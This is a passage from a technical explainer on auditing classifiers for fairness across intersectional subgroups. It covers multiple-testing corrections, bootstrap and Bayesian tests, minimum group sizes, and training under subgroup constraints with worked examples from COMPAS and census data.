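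The scan also picked out 202 women charged with misdemeanours whose COMPAS scores were 2, 3, 6, 9 or 10. Only 21% of them reoffended, compared with a predicted 38%. This gap was larger, but the evidence for it was weaker, with a p-value of 0.035. It is hard to see why the model would overstate the risk for women who scored 3 or 6 but not for those who scored 4 or 5. The model may well overstate the risk for some women charged with misdemeanours, but the list of scores looks fitted to the sample, even though Zhang and Neill penalised complicated descriptions. The penalty had removed prior offences and race from the description of this group.

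### Testing on held-out data

The simplest remedy is to search one half of the data and test the selected subgroup on the other half. Because the second half was not used to choose the subgroup, its estimate of the gap is unbiased and an ordinary test is valid. Zhang and Neill tried this on several other data sets. In the held-out half, the significant subgroups had errors in the same direction but smaller, as one would expect after a search.

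Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for both the search and the test. If the auditor splits the 50 people in each combination evenly, 25 remain for the test. A one-sided test at the 5% level then detects a true gap of 20 points only about half the time, even if the search has already picked out the right group. Splitting therefore suits large data sets and searches that end with one or two candidates. It is also the only one of these remedies that works however the analyst searched, even if they tried several families of subgroups without keeping a record.

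### Correcting for the number of tests

An auditor who wants to use all the data at once can require stronger evidence for each subgroup. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 1,024 subgroups, each is tested at a level of 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005, which keeps the chance of one or more false flags to at most 5%. In groups of 50, only gaps of 30 points or more qualify, and the chance of detecting a true gap of 20 points falls from 78% with a single test to 8%. Restoring the 78% chance takes about three times as many people in each group.

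The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flags that are false. The auditor sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one, in position k, that is at most k × 0.05/M, and flags the k subgroups with the smallest p-values. The cut-off loosens as the number of strong results grows.

Suppose the classifier accepts 20% of people in 50 of the 1,024 combinations, 80% in another 50, and 50% in the remaining 924. There are then 100 true gaps of 30 points. With 50 people in each combination, the expected results are:

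| Method, at the 5% level | Smallest gap flagged | True gaps found, out of 100 | False flags, out of 924 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16 points | 99 | 30 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 22 points | 94 | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 30 points | 58 | Almost always 0 |

Benjamini-Hochberg works well here because real disparities are common. If only one combination had a real disparity, the procedure would be nearly as strict as Bonferroni. Its guarantee applies to the list of flags as a whole, so someone accused because of a single flag can't assume that this flag has only a 5% chance of being false.

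Either correction has to count every subgroup the auditor searched and every fairness measure the auditor tested, including any left out of the report. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) warn in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* that an auditor could hide real bias by reporting only the most favourable measure, and they ask auditors to publish every measure they tested.

### Bounds that hold for every subgroup at once

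*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) separates flagging groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance from certifying that a group's disparity is acceptable. Cherian and Candès use Benjamini-Hochberg for flagging. For certification, they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate, because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag.

For certification they use the bootstrap, which imitates sampling error by drawing new samples from the data. To find lower bounds on every subgroup's gap, the auditor:

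1. Draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. Calculates how far each subgroup's gap in the new sample exceeds its gap in the original data, and scales the difference according to the subgroup's size.
3. Records the largest scaled difference over all the subgroups.
4. Repeats this several hundred times and takes the value t that 95% of the recorded maxima do not exceed.

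The lower bound for a subgroup G is then

measured gap − t × s(G) / P(G)²

where P(G) is the subgroup's share of the sample and s(G) is the scaling factor. A similar calculation gives upper bounds. In large samples there is a 95% chance that all the bounds hold together, so an auditor can look through the results, choose any subgroup and quote its bound without a further correction. The bootstrap takes account of the overlap between subgroups, which makes it less cautious than Bonferroni. The guarantee even covers infinite families if their VC dimension is finite.

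Estimates for small groups are again the least precise. With the scaling that Cherian and Candès recommend, the margin of error grows at the usual rate as groups shrink to a chosen size, such as 1% of the sample, and much faster below that size. With a 1% threshold, a group that makes up 0.5% of the sample has a margin four times as wide as a group at 1%, instead of the usual 1.4 times. The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to all hold at once 90% of the time did so in 81% of trials with 200 people and 88% with 1,600.

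Cherian and Candès also audited COMPAS on 6,781 defendants, with subgroups defined by combinations of race, sex and age. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least 5 percentage points above average and allowed up to 10% of flags to be false. The procedure flagged nearly every subgroup under 25. Among Black defendants, whose high false positive rate was already well known, it found the problem mainly among the young.

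This can be true even though Zhang and Neill's model predicted too little reoffending among young men. They compared predicted with actual reoffending among all young men, while a false positive rate covers only those who did not reoffend. If a group reoffends more often than average, a tool can mark many of its members as high risk and still underestimate the group's overall risk. A statistical test can show that one of these gaps is real, but it cannot determine which measure of fairness matters.

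### Borrowing strength from larger groups

The methods so far estimate each subgroup's rate from its own members. Another approach is to assume that related groups resemble each other, so that data about women and about Black people also provide some information about Black women. Statisticians call the result a shrinkage estimate, because it pulls unreliable figures towards a more typical value. A simple version is

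estimate = average + τ² / (τ² + σ²) × (measured rate − average)

where σ is the standard error of the group's measured rate and τ is the standard deviation of the true rates across groups. Suppose the average acceptance rate is 50%, τ is 5 points, and the classifier accepted 26% of a group of 50. The fraction is then about one third, so the estimated gap is 8 points instead of 24. For a group of 5,000 with the same measured rate, the estimated gap is more than 23 points. For the perfectly fair classifier, τ is zero, and all 1,024 estimates return to 50%.

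Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) used a more elaborate model in *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness*. It predicts each group's rate from its race, sex and other attributes, then lets the estimate depart from that prediction if the group has enough data to justify it. They tested it by estimating the largest weighted violation from 1% of a data set and comparing that with estimates from the full data. On Adult, a data set of incomes from the 1994 US census, raw rates gave an average error of 0.028 and their model gave 0.011. On COMPAS the errors were 0.028 and 0.015. The choice of model matters, because a Bayesian neural network did worse than the raw rates on both data sets, with errors of 0.031 and 0.051.

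Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested a related method on US hospital records of patients with diabetes. They trained a model to predict which patients would return within 30 days, and treated another 73,988 admissions as the full population. From these they drew samples of 5,000, which they divided into 32 subgroups by race, age and sex. Nearly half the subgroups had fewer than 25 people, and one sample had only six Hispanic women over 80.

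Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression to the 32 measured rates, with a term for each race, age band and sex and for each combination of all three. A penalty on large coefficients controls how far the estimates can differ from a common average. With no penalty the regression returns the raw rates, and with a very large one it gives every group the same rate. They chose the penalty whose estimates best predicted data left out of the fit.

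The resulting estimates were much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for small groups, though simpler shrinkage formulas did about as well. The uncertainty fell much less. The regression's confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible values for each rate, were at most 20% narrower than the standard ones. Collecting about 56% more data would narrow them by the same amount. That is useful, but for a group of six people it is equivalent to adding only about three more.

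The regression can also test whether a combination of attributes matters beyond the separate effect of each. If a model performs badly for Black women, the auditor can check whether separate terms for race and sex explain the poor performance, or whether adding a term for their combination improves the fit. This takes one test for the whole data set instead of one for each subgroup.

Shrinkage can erase a real disparity that affects only one group. Suppose the classifier mistreats a single combination out of 1,024, with a true gap of 20 points. The true rates then hardly vary overall, so τ is tiny. With 50 people in the group, the simple formula shrinks a measured gap of 20 points to less than 0.2. Models based on attributes have a similar weakness. For the classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, they would pull Black women's rate in a small sample towards the 50% that race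 and sex separately predict. Shrinkage estimates are therefore better for describing the general pattern of disparities than for ruling out mistreatment of a particular group.

### A test that adapts to group size

Many audits compare each gap with a fixed threshold and use no statistical test. Ferrara and colleagues propose testing whether chance could explain the gap, with a method that depends on how much data there is. They compare a subgroup's acceptance rate p with the rate q among everyone else.

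The auditor first counts the people accepted and rejected inside the subgroup and outside it. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its standard error:

z = (p − q) / √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/m)

Here n is the number of people in the subgroup and m is the number outside it. The disparity is statistically significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

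The Wald test fails badly in tiny groups. One subgroup in the Adult dataset had two members, and the classifier rejected both. Their measured acceptance rate was zero, so the formula gave that rate a standard error of zero. The resulting 95% interval for the gap ran from −20.4 to −19.2 points, which is far too narrow for a group of two. An ordinary bootstrap gave the same interval, because resampling two rejected people can only produce more rejected people.

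When any count is below 30, Ferrara and colleagues switch to a Bayesian method, the Dirichlet-multinomial model. They start by treating every split of the population among the four categories as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one imaginary person to each count. They then draw many plausible sets of four probabilities, given the data, and calculate the gap for each. If the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero, they report a disparity. For the group of two, the interval ran from −19 to 49 points. In a group of 1,522 Black people, the two methods agreed to within about half a point.

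Ferrara and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 random splits of COMPAS and of Adult, and compared their test with a fixed threshold of 10 points. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded 10 points in every split, but the intervals were too wide to rule out chance. In another, the gap exceeded 10 points in about half of the splits, so the threshold's result depended on which people were in the test data. Their test found no significant disparity in that subgroup in any split. In a large Adult subgroup, the gap was clearly not due to chance, but the threshold missed it because it was below 10 points. Weighting by size did not solve the problem, since no single cut-off for the weighted violation separated the significant disparities from the rest.

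Switching between methods made a modest difference overall. On Adult, using the Wald test almost everywhere produced 1,159 findings across all subgroups and splits, and switching at 30 produced 1,097. The total hardly changed for switch points from 10 to 1,000.

One weakness of the method is that its starting assumption pulls small groups towards an acceptance rate of 50%, which is why the interval for the two rejected people leans towards favourable treatment. If a classifier accepts 10% of people overall, a group of one accepted person already counts as significantly favoured. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that the starting assumption is a choice, and show that auditors can base it on the training data instead.

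The other weakness is more serious for an audit of many subgroups. The procedure tests each subgroup at the chosen level but does not correct for the number of tests, so the auditor has to. Without that correction, the procedure would still produce dozens of false findings from the fair classifier's 1,024 combinations.

### The resolution limit

Some groups are too small for any result to demonstrate a disadvantage. Suppose a classifier rejects 90% of the population. The worst it can do to a group of n people is reject them all, but even if it treats them like everyone else, this happens by chance with probability 0.9ⁿ. That is 35% for ten people, 12% for 20 and 2.5% for 35. A test at the 5% level that looks for gaps in both directions allows 2.5% for each, which is why Ferrara and colleagues find that a group needs at least 35 members, all rejected, before their test can show a disadvantage.

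Their Bayesian test gives a general formula. If r is the rejection rate among everyone else, which a large sample estimates closely, and α is the level of the test, the smallest group that can show a disadvantage has

n ≥ ln(α/2) / ln(r) − 1

The table applies this at the 5% level, first to a single subgroup and then with a Bonferroni correction for 1,024.

| Rejection rate | Smallest group, one test | Smallest group, 1,024 tests |
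|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 15 |
| 70% | 10 | 29 |
| 90% | 35 | 100 |
| 99% | 367 | 1,056 |

These sizes are for a classifier that rejects every member of the group. If it treats the group badly but accepts some members, the group has to be larger. The minimum size is highest for scarce goods, such as places at a selective university or interviews for a popular job, because the classifier rejects almost everyone anyway. Ferrara's 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below the minimum a "no-power zone". Auditors can work out before they start which subgroups fall into it, and decide whether to collect more data or leave those groups out of any claim of fairness.

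### Who has to prove what

When the data cannot settle the question, the verdict depends on who has to prove their case. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two tests, both of which require the classifier to reach a minimum accuracy c in every group. The optimist presumes that the classifier is fair until the data prove otherwise. The pessimist presumes that it is unfair. For a group of n people with measured accuracy a, both calculate

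a ± 1.64 × √(a(1 − a)/n)

The optimist declares the classifier unfair only if the upper end of this range is below c for some group, while the pessimist declares it fair only if the lower end is above c for every group. Suppose c is 70% and the classifier gets 12 of the 20 people in a group right. The range runs from 42% to 78%, which includes 70%, so the optimist lets the classifier pass and the pessimist does not.

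The choice of test can change the result greatly. Himmelreich and colleagues trained a classifier on COMPAS data and calculated the highest standard it could meet under each test. They measured accuracy partly on the training data, so the figures overstate its performance. The result was 99.4% under the optimist's test, based on a group of 1,563 Black men aged 25 to 45, and 79.1% under the pessimist's, based on six Native American men of the same ages. On a German credit data set, the two results were 94% and 12%, and the lower figure came from a group of two people.

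The pessimist's formula has the same fault as the Wald test in small groups. If a group has only one member and the classifier is right about that person, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that accuracy is certain to be 100%. With an exact calculation, at least 29 people, all classified correctly, are needed to show at the 5% level that accuracy is above 90%.

Himmelreich and colleagues leave multiple testing out of their formulas, but the optimist needs to correct for it, because each additional group is another chance to wrongly call a fair classifier unfair. The pessimist doesn't need a correction to avoid false certificates. A classifier must pass in every group to be certified, so if its accuracy is too low in one group, its chance of certification is at most 5% however many other groups there are. But testing more groups makes good classifiers less likely to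 be certified. One that has a 95% chance of passing in each of 1,024 separate groups has practically no chance of passing in all of them.

The two rules also create different incentives. The optimist's rule protects developers who have little data about a group from accusation, so they may prefer not to collect more, whereas the pessimist's rule counts missing data against them. In experiments on 18 data sets, Himmelreich and colleagues found that both scores tended to rise as they added data about the critical group, but the added records were also used in training and could have improved the classifier. They suggest that the pessimist's approach may suit uses with greater ethical risks. A practical argument for it is that developers can usually collect more data, while rejected applicants cannot. But if the standard covers hundreds of tiny groups, the pessimist's rule effectively bans use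 of the classifier.

Whichever side has the burden of proof, failing to show a disparity does not show that there is none. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in false negative rates across their 32 groups of patients, but concluded that the samples were too small because the intervals were wide enough to include large differences. To show fairness, an auditor has to choose a tolerance and show that the whole interval lies within it. The table gives 95% intervals for four subgroups when the overall acceptance rate is 50%. A positive gap means that the classifier accepts fewer members, and the last column applies a Bonferroni correction.

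| People in subgroup | Measured gap | Interval, one subgroup tested | Interval, 1,024 tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 points | −14 to 14 | −29 to 29 |
| 50 | 24 points | 12 to 36 | −1 to 49 |
| 1,000 | 2 points | −1 to 5 | −4 to 8 |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 17 to 23 | 14 to 26 |

With a tolerance of 10 points, the classifier treats the third subgroup acceptably and the fourth unacceptably, even after the correction. The first subgroup has no measured gap, but the data cannot show that its treatment is acceptable. The second has an unacceptable gap if it was the only subgroup the auditor tested. If it was the worst of 1,024, an audit report should list it as undecided rather than as a pass.

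## Training a classifier under many subgroup constraints

A developer who confirms a disparity can retrain the classifier to remove it. But subgroups overlap, so a change that helps Black women may create a new disparity for women over 60. Kearns and colleagues therefore train the classifier with limits on disparity for every subgroup in the family at once.

### The constrained problem

The developer wants the classifier with the fewest errors among those that treat every subgroup acceptably:

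minimise the error rate of D, subject to α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every g in G

Here D is a randomised classifier, which is a list of ordinary classifiers with a probability for each. For each person, the developer draws one classifier from the list and uses its answer. The error rate and the false positive rates of D are averages over the list.

Choosing between classifiers at random can achieve rates that no single classifier on the list achieves. For example, one classifier might accept only Black men and white women, and another only Black women and white men. If a lender tosses a fair coin to choose between them for each applicant, everyone has a 50% chance of acceptance. Randomising also makes the problem linear, because the average rates change in proportion to the probability of choosing each classifier.

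A constant classifier gives everyone the same answer, so it satisfies the constraints for every possible subgroup. A feasible solution therefore always exists if the developer's family of classifiers includes a constant one, as Kearns and colleagues assume. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) argues that a thousand or more subgroup constraints could make the solution suboptimal or infeasible. The loss of accuracy is the more serious worry, since infeasibility could arise only if the family had no constant classifier.

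A training method is worth using only if it achieves a better trade-off between error and violation than choosing at random between the unconstrained classifier and a constant one. On the crime data, the unconstrained classifier has an error rate of 12% and a weighted violation of 0.026, while labelling every community low-crime gives an error rate of 30% and no violation. Using the unconstrained classifier 19% of the time and the constant one 81% of the time would cut the violation to 0.005, with an error rate of 27%.

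### Turning the constraints into a game

The family G may contain infinitely many subgroups, but many of them coincide on a fixed sample. Two subgroup rules that pick out the same people impose the same constraint, and two classifiers that give the same answers for everyone in the sample are interchangeable. By Sauer's lemma, there are then only finitely many distinct subgroups and classifiers. For the 1,994 communities in the crime data and subgroups of VC dimension 19, the lemma allows at most about 4 × 10⁴⁵ subgroups. That is too many for any computer to list, but Kearns and colleagues only need the number to be finite to restate the problem as a game with the same solution.

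The restatement uses a Lagrangian, which replaces each limit with a penalty for exceeding it:

L(D, λ) = error rate of D + Σ λ(g) × (weighted violation of g − γ)

The sum runs over the subgroups, and λ(g) is the weight on subgroup g's excess violation. In the full version, each subgroup has one weight for a rate that is too high and another for a rate that is too low. One player, the Learner, picks D to make L as small as possible. The other, the Auditor, picks the weights to make L as large as possible. If some subgroup's violation exceeds γ, the Auditor can increase L by raising that subgroup's weight. If none does, the Auditor's best choice is to set every weight to zero. At equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, D is the most accurate classifier that keeps every subgroup's violation within γ.

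Kearns and colleagues cap the sum of the penalty weights on the subgroup constraints at a number C. The Auditor's best reply is to put all of C on the worst-treated subgroup if its violation exceeds γ, and otherwise to set every weight to zero. Because the penalty is capped, the Learner may do better by exceeding the limit slightly and accepting the penalty. If the players come within ν of an equilibrium, the error rate is at most 2ν above the best possible, and no violation exceeds γ + (1 + 2ν)/C.

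Each player's best reply is a single cost-sensitive classification problem. For the Auditor, it is the search for the worst-treated subgroup. For the Learner, every negative label costs nothing, and the cost of a positive label depends on the person. If the Auditor has put a price of λ on one subgroup because its false positive rate is too high, the costs in a sample of n people are:

| Person | Cost of a positive label |
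|---|---|
| Truly positive | −1/n |
| Truly negative, in the subgroup | (1 + λ(1 − s))/n |
| Truly negative, outside the subgroup | (1 − λs)/n |

Here s is the subgroup's share of the truly negative people. If the subgroup's rate is too low, the signs in front of λ reverse. If several subgroups have penalties, their terms are summed. The theory assumes that each player has a learning oracle, a procedure that always returns the best rule in a family for any weighted data set. In practice, the players have to use heuristics.

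### One round with ten people

Suppose a court's tool labels defendants as high risk (positive) or low risk, using only whether they are under 25 and whether the police have arrested them before. Age is the protected attribute, so G contains "under 25" and "25 or older". Let γ = 0.06 and C = 10. The fourth column of the table gives the labels that minimise errors when there is no penalty.

| Defendants | Would reoffend | Would not | First label | Cost of a high-risk label after the penalty, in tenths | New label |
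|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, arrested before | 3 | 2 | High | 3 × (−1) + 2 × 7 = 11 | Low |
| 25 or older, arrested before | 1 | 0 | High | −1 | High |
| 25 or older, never arrested | 1 | 3 | Low | −1 + 3 × (−3) = −10 | High |

The first classifier makes three errors. It labels both harmless defendants under 25 as high risk and one older defendant who would reoffend as low risk. Its false positive rate is 100% for the under-25s, 0% for older defendants and 40% overall. The weighted violation for the under-25s is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, twice the limit, so the Auditor applies the full penalty of 10 to this violation.

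The under-25s are two of the five truly negative people, so s = 0.4. The penalty for labelling a harmless young defendant as high risk is now 1 + 10 × 0.6 = 7 tenths. For a harmless older defendant it is 1 − 10 × 0.4 = −3 tenths, so the Learner reduces its total penalty by wrongly labelling older people as high risk. Those errors narrow the gap, just as correctly labelling harmless young people does. The new classifier labels everyone aged 25 or over as high risk and everyone younger as low risk. It makes six errors, and the disparity is as large as before but in the opposite direction. The classifier for the crime data swung back and forth in the same way during its early rounds.

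The algorithms limit such overreactions by averaging over rounds. An equal mix of the two classifiers has a false positive rate of 50% in both age groups, so its violation is zero, but its error rate is 45%. The most accurate solution within the limit uses the first classifier half the time and, the other half, one that labels only the older defendant with a previous arrest as high risk. Its error rate is 35% and its violation is exactly 0.06.

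The right penalty per unit of violation in this example is about 0.83. Moving from the first classifier to the one that flags a single defendant adds 0.1 to the error rate and reduces the violation by 0.12, and 0.1/0.12 is about 0.83. At that penalty, both classifiers give the Learner the same total loss, so it can mix them. A penalty of 10 is far too high, but the Auditor can average 0.83 by applying it in about one round in twelve.

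### Two ways to play

Kearns and colleagues give two algorithms for reaching an equilibrium. The no-regret algorithm is guaranteed to finish in polynomial time, while fictitious play is simpler but guaranteed to converge only in the limit.

In the no-regret algorithm, the Learner sums the costs from all previous rounds, adds random noise, and picks the classifier with the lowest total. The noise stops small changes in the costs from causing abrupt switches between classifiers. Over many rounds, the Learner's average result comes close to that of the best fixed classifier chosen in hindsight, and the shortfall is its average regret. The Auditor responds each round to the Learner's current mix of classifiers. If both players have low average regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium.

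The number of rounds is

T = 4√n × ln(2/δ) / ν⁴

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 2,000 people and ν = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 106 million rounds. Each round is also expensive. The noise gives the Learner a mix of classifiers too large to write down, so the algorithm has to estimate the mix by training many classifiers with fresh noise. For subgroups of VC dimension 19, the printed formula gives about 2 billion of them per round, multiplied by an unspecified constant.

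Even then, the guarantee is weak. The algorithm sets C to 1/ν, or 20, so the final violation could be as high as γ + 0.055. On the crime data, the violation was only 0.026 before any fairness training. Reducing the 0.055 to about 0.005 would take roughly a trillion rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithm might do much better in practice. Kearns and colleagues left experiments with it for later.

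In fictitious play, each player replies to the other's average behaviour so far. The procedure for each round is:

1. The Learner finds the best classifier against the average of all the Auditor's past prices.
2. The Auditor finds the subgroup treated worst by an equal mix of all the Learner's past classifiers, and charges C if its violation exceeds γ.
3. Both add their choices to the record.

The final classifier is an equal mix of all the classifiers the Learner has played. Each round needs only one call to each player's oracle and no random noise. However, the method has no useful guarantee on how many rounds it needs. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play converges in games of this type, but her bound is far too slow to help when the players have a huge number of choices.

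In 2018, Kearns and colleagues noted a conjecture that fictitious play converges quickly under fairly general conditions. Samuel Karlin had proposed in 1959 that the distance from equilibrium after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, so halving the distance takes four times as many rounds. Researchers had already refuted this for games in which an adversary breaks ties between equally good moves. In *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, Wang (2025) then found a game with ten actions per player in which no ties occur after the first round and fictitious play converges only as fast as 1/t^(1/3).

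*Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, 2026) constructs a game for every whole number k from 2 upwards in which the distance after t rounds shrinks like 1/t^(1/k). In the game for k = 8, each player has 76 actions, and halving the distance takes 256 times as many rounds. A computer has checked the proof. Developers therefore cannot rely on a general guarantee of fast convergence. However, these games were designed to be slow, and nothing in the proofs suggests that training for fairness produces games like them. It is still unknown which features of a game guarantee faster convergence.

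A developer can also measure progress by calculating how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply. If neither could gain much, the game is close to equilibrium. But this calculation needs reliable oracles, and a heuristic that misses the worst-treated subgroup will make the possible gain look smaller than it is.

### When the list of groups is short

Both algorithms build on *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018), which treats fair training as a series of weighted classification problems. Its method works with any type of classifier and many definitions of fairness, but needs everyone's protected attributes during training. The method solves essentially the same game, except that the Auditor keeps a separate penalty for every subgroup and adjusts all of them in every round.

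Keeping a separate penalty weight for every subgroup is practical for a list like New York's 23 groups. The toolkit AIF360 runs the method for 50 rounds by default, far fewer than the thousands that fictitious play needs. The 59,048 conjunctions of ten yes/no attributes are also manageable. But with the 5.8 billion conjunctions in the largest census data sets, each round would take more than an hour and a half at a million subgroups a second. With linear threshold rules on 18 attributes, there are too many subgroups to store the weights. Kearns and colleagues avoid this problem because their Auditor selects only one subgroup per round.

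### The experiments of 2018

Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on four data sets, with C = 10. The Auditor searched with the regression heuristic. The Learner used a similar heuristic, which predicted each label's cost from all the attributes and chose the label with the lower predicted cost.

| Data set | Records | Protected attributes | Error of the best constant answer | Did the game settle? |
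|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | 30% | Mostly, within 8,000 rounds |
| Law School | 2,053 | 4 | 49% | Yes, within thousands of rounds |
| Student | 396 | 5 | 47% | Less clearly |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | 50% | Not after about 180,000 rounds |

On Communities and Crime, training cut the largest violation the Auditor could find from 0.026 to below 0.005, while the error rate rose from 12% to 16%. The benchmark, mixing in the constant classifier, would have raised it to 27%. In the earlier experiments on the same data, eliminating the measured violation required an error rate of about 21%. Per unit of unfairness removed, the last reductions therefore raised the error rate much more than the first ones.

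The trade-off between accuracy and fairness differed between data sets. On Law School, each further reduction in unfairness lowered accuracy by about the same amount. On Student, reducing the subgroup violation to zero raised error by about 2 points. Training for marginal fairness left larger subgroup violations on every data set except Law School. On Student, it raised error by more than 3 points and still left a violation of 0.002.

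The results on Adult did not follow the theory. The error rate kept oscillating, and a looser limit did not reliably lower it. The heuristics are the likely reason. They probably also explain a few cases in which training for marginal fairness produced classifiers slightly better on both error and subgroup fairness, which could not happen with perfect oracles.

Kearns and colleagues argue that the algorithm is useful even when it doesn't converge. Every round produces a mix of classifiers with a measured error rate and fairness violation, and the developer can keep the mixes with the best trade-offs between the two from all rounds and values of γ. This is reasonable, but all the measurements come from the training data, and choosing the best of many thousands of results favours those that look good by chance.

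### Protecting only the larger subgroups

Kim and colleagues reduce the number of constraints before training by dropping the smallest full combinations, meaning those that specify a value for every attribute. On Communities and Crime, 18 yes/no attributes allow 262,144 full combinations, but only 1,180 occur in the data. Of those, 1,175 contain at most 1% of the communities, so with the minimum set at 1%, only five were protected individually. The experiments also protected single attributes and pairs of attributes.

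Including the broader groups matters partly because weighted violations can add up. In an example from the paper, two attributes divide people into four equal groups with acceptance rates of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10%. Each group's weighted violation is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. The two favoured groups share a value of one attribute, so together they form a broader group with a violation of 0.2. A limit of 0.1 on the full combinations would allow twice that violation on a single attribute.

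The doubly-regressing method trains a classifier that produces a score for each person, such as a probability of repaying a loan. Its steps are:

1. For each person, record +1 for every protected group that includes them and −1 for every group that does not.
2. Give each group a weight, and combine each person's record into a single number.
3. Train a small model, the discriminator, to predict that number from the classifier's score.
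4. Adjust the weights and the discriminator to improve this prediction.
5. Adjust the classifier to reduce both its own errors and the accuracy of the prediction.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5.

If the scores help to predict group membership, the classifier is treating at least one group differently. The weights and the discriminator therefore serve the same purpose as the Auditor, but with small numerical adjustments instead of a search through separate subgroups. In a check on one data set, nearly all the weight went to a single group. The method compares the whole distribution of scores, which is stricter than comparing acceptance rates. Two groups can have the same acceptance rate even if most accepted people in one group only just passed.

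The method needs only one discriminator for any number of groups, so its running time grows slowly as groups are added. In a test with about 65,000 artificial records, going from 16 full combinations of attributes to 16,384 increased the running time by 27%. The method can also use records with missing attributes. Someone whose race is unknown still counts in the comparison of men and women, which could help with audits like New York's, where missing data is common.

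Kim and colleagues found that their method performed about as well as the alternatives when few subgroups were small. On the Communities and Crime dataset, it achieved better marginal and subgroup fairness than a method that protected only single attributes. It also achieved better marginal fairness than a simplified version of Kearns and colleagues' game, but that version protected only full combinations of attributes and was trained by numerical adjustment, so the original might have performed differently.

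The fairness gains could come with a large loss of accuracy. On a larger version of Adult, with 48,842 records, a version of the method that equalises both true and false positive rates reduced the largest weighted gap in false positive rates from 0.028 to 0.0004 and the gap in true positive rates from 0.057 to 0.006. Accuracy dropped from 85.5% to 80.4%. Predicting an income below the threshold for everyone would be about 76% accurate on this data set, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over that baseline. A rival method, FairICP, had the same accuracy but left larger gaps.

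Kim and colleagues found that training reliably reduced disparities on held-out data for large subgroups. Lowering the minimum subgroup size did not help the smallest ones, whose improvements centred on zero or were negative at every minimum they chose. Leaving those subgroups out of the constraints therefore gives up little protection, but the developer should not describe the classifier as fair to them.

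*MIFair* (2026) describes another method that adds a penalty during training. The penalty is based on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On a task with more than two possible answers, the strongest penalty reduced the paper's measure of unfairness by 96% and accuracy by 9.1%.

### Adding constraints only when needed

*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* covers every subgroup in the family but adds a fairness constraint only when a candidate classifier violates it. The solver starts with no fairness constraints and finds a candidate classifier. It then searches for a subgroup whose violation exceeds γ, adds a constraint for that subgroup, and looks for a new classifier. It stops when it can find neither a violated constraint nor a more accurate classifier, or when time runs out.

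In tests on five Californian census data sets, the solver never added more than 47 constraints. One data set had 56 million conjunctions, and when these were the subgroups, the solver needed about ten constraints on average. A few constraints were enough because subgroups overlap heavily, so limiting the disparity for one also limits it for many others.

Each run trained on 10,000 people and was limited to four hours, with up to five minutes for each search for a violated subgroup. The limit on violations was 0.01 on four data sets and 0.005 on the fifth, where even the unconstrained classifier met 0.01. When the solver trained against conjunctions, it kept violations among them almost exactly within the limit on the training data. The loss of accuracy was modest, and negligible on some data sets. On new people, violations were slightly higher but mostly stayed below 1.5 times the limit.

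The solver did better than GerryFair, the software that implements Kearns and colleagues' fictitious play. GerryFair ran for 2,880 rounds, which should have taken four hours but often took almost twice as long. On one data set, its classifiers were less accurate than the solver's and exceeded the limit even on the training data. The solver's classifiers were more accurate when the protected subgroups were conjunctions than when they were linear threshold subgroups, because the linear threshold family is larger and imposes more constraints.

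The solver returns a single linear classifier instead of a randomised mix. In a variation of the method, adding a small penalty for each attribute used set more than half of the classifier's weights to zero, mostly with little change in accuracy. A defendant or loan applicant could check such a classifier more easily.

The main limitation is the type of classifier the method can train. It can't handle large neural networks, and even with a set of three rules, each joining several conditions, the solver sometimes failed to find a good set within four hours. The paper suggests combining its subgroup search with other training methods, which seems the most promising approach for larger models. A developer could train a neural network by adjusting its weights numerically and use exact search over conjunctions as the Auditor. This would replace the regression heuristic, the weakest part of the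 2018 experiments.

### What the lost accuracy buys

On the Communities and Crime dataset, an increase in the error rate from 12% to 16% means about 80 more misclassified communities out of 1,994. In return, the gap between the worst-treated subgroup's false positives and the number expected at the overall rate fell from about 52 to fewer than ten. Kearns and colleagues report only the total error, so we can't tell which communities the extra errors affected or whether they were false positives or false negatives.

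The constraints protect any subgroup with an unusual rate, whatever its history, so they may also benefit people the developer did not have in mind. In the brute-force check, for instance, the false positive rate before fairness training was higher in whiter communities.

The constraint doesn't distinguish between different ways of closing a gap, so an equal false positive rate of 50% satisfies it just as well as an equal rate of zero. In the ten-person example, the most accurate classifier with no violation labels only one defendant as high risk. It spares two harmless young defendants that label but misses three young defendants who would reoffend, so their future victims are harmed. The classifier from the second round shows another way to close the gap, which is to wrongly label harmless older people as high risk.

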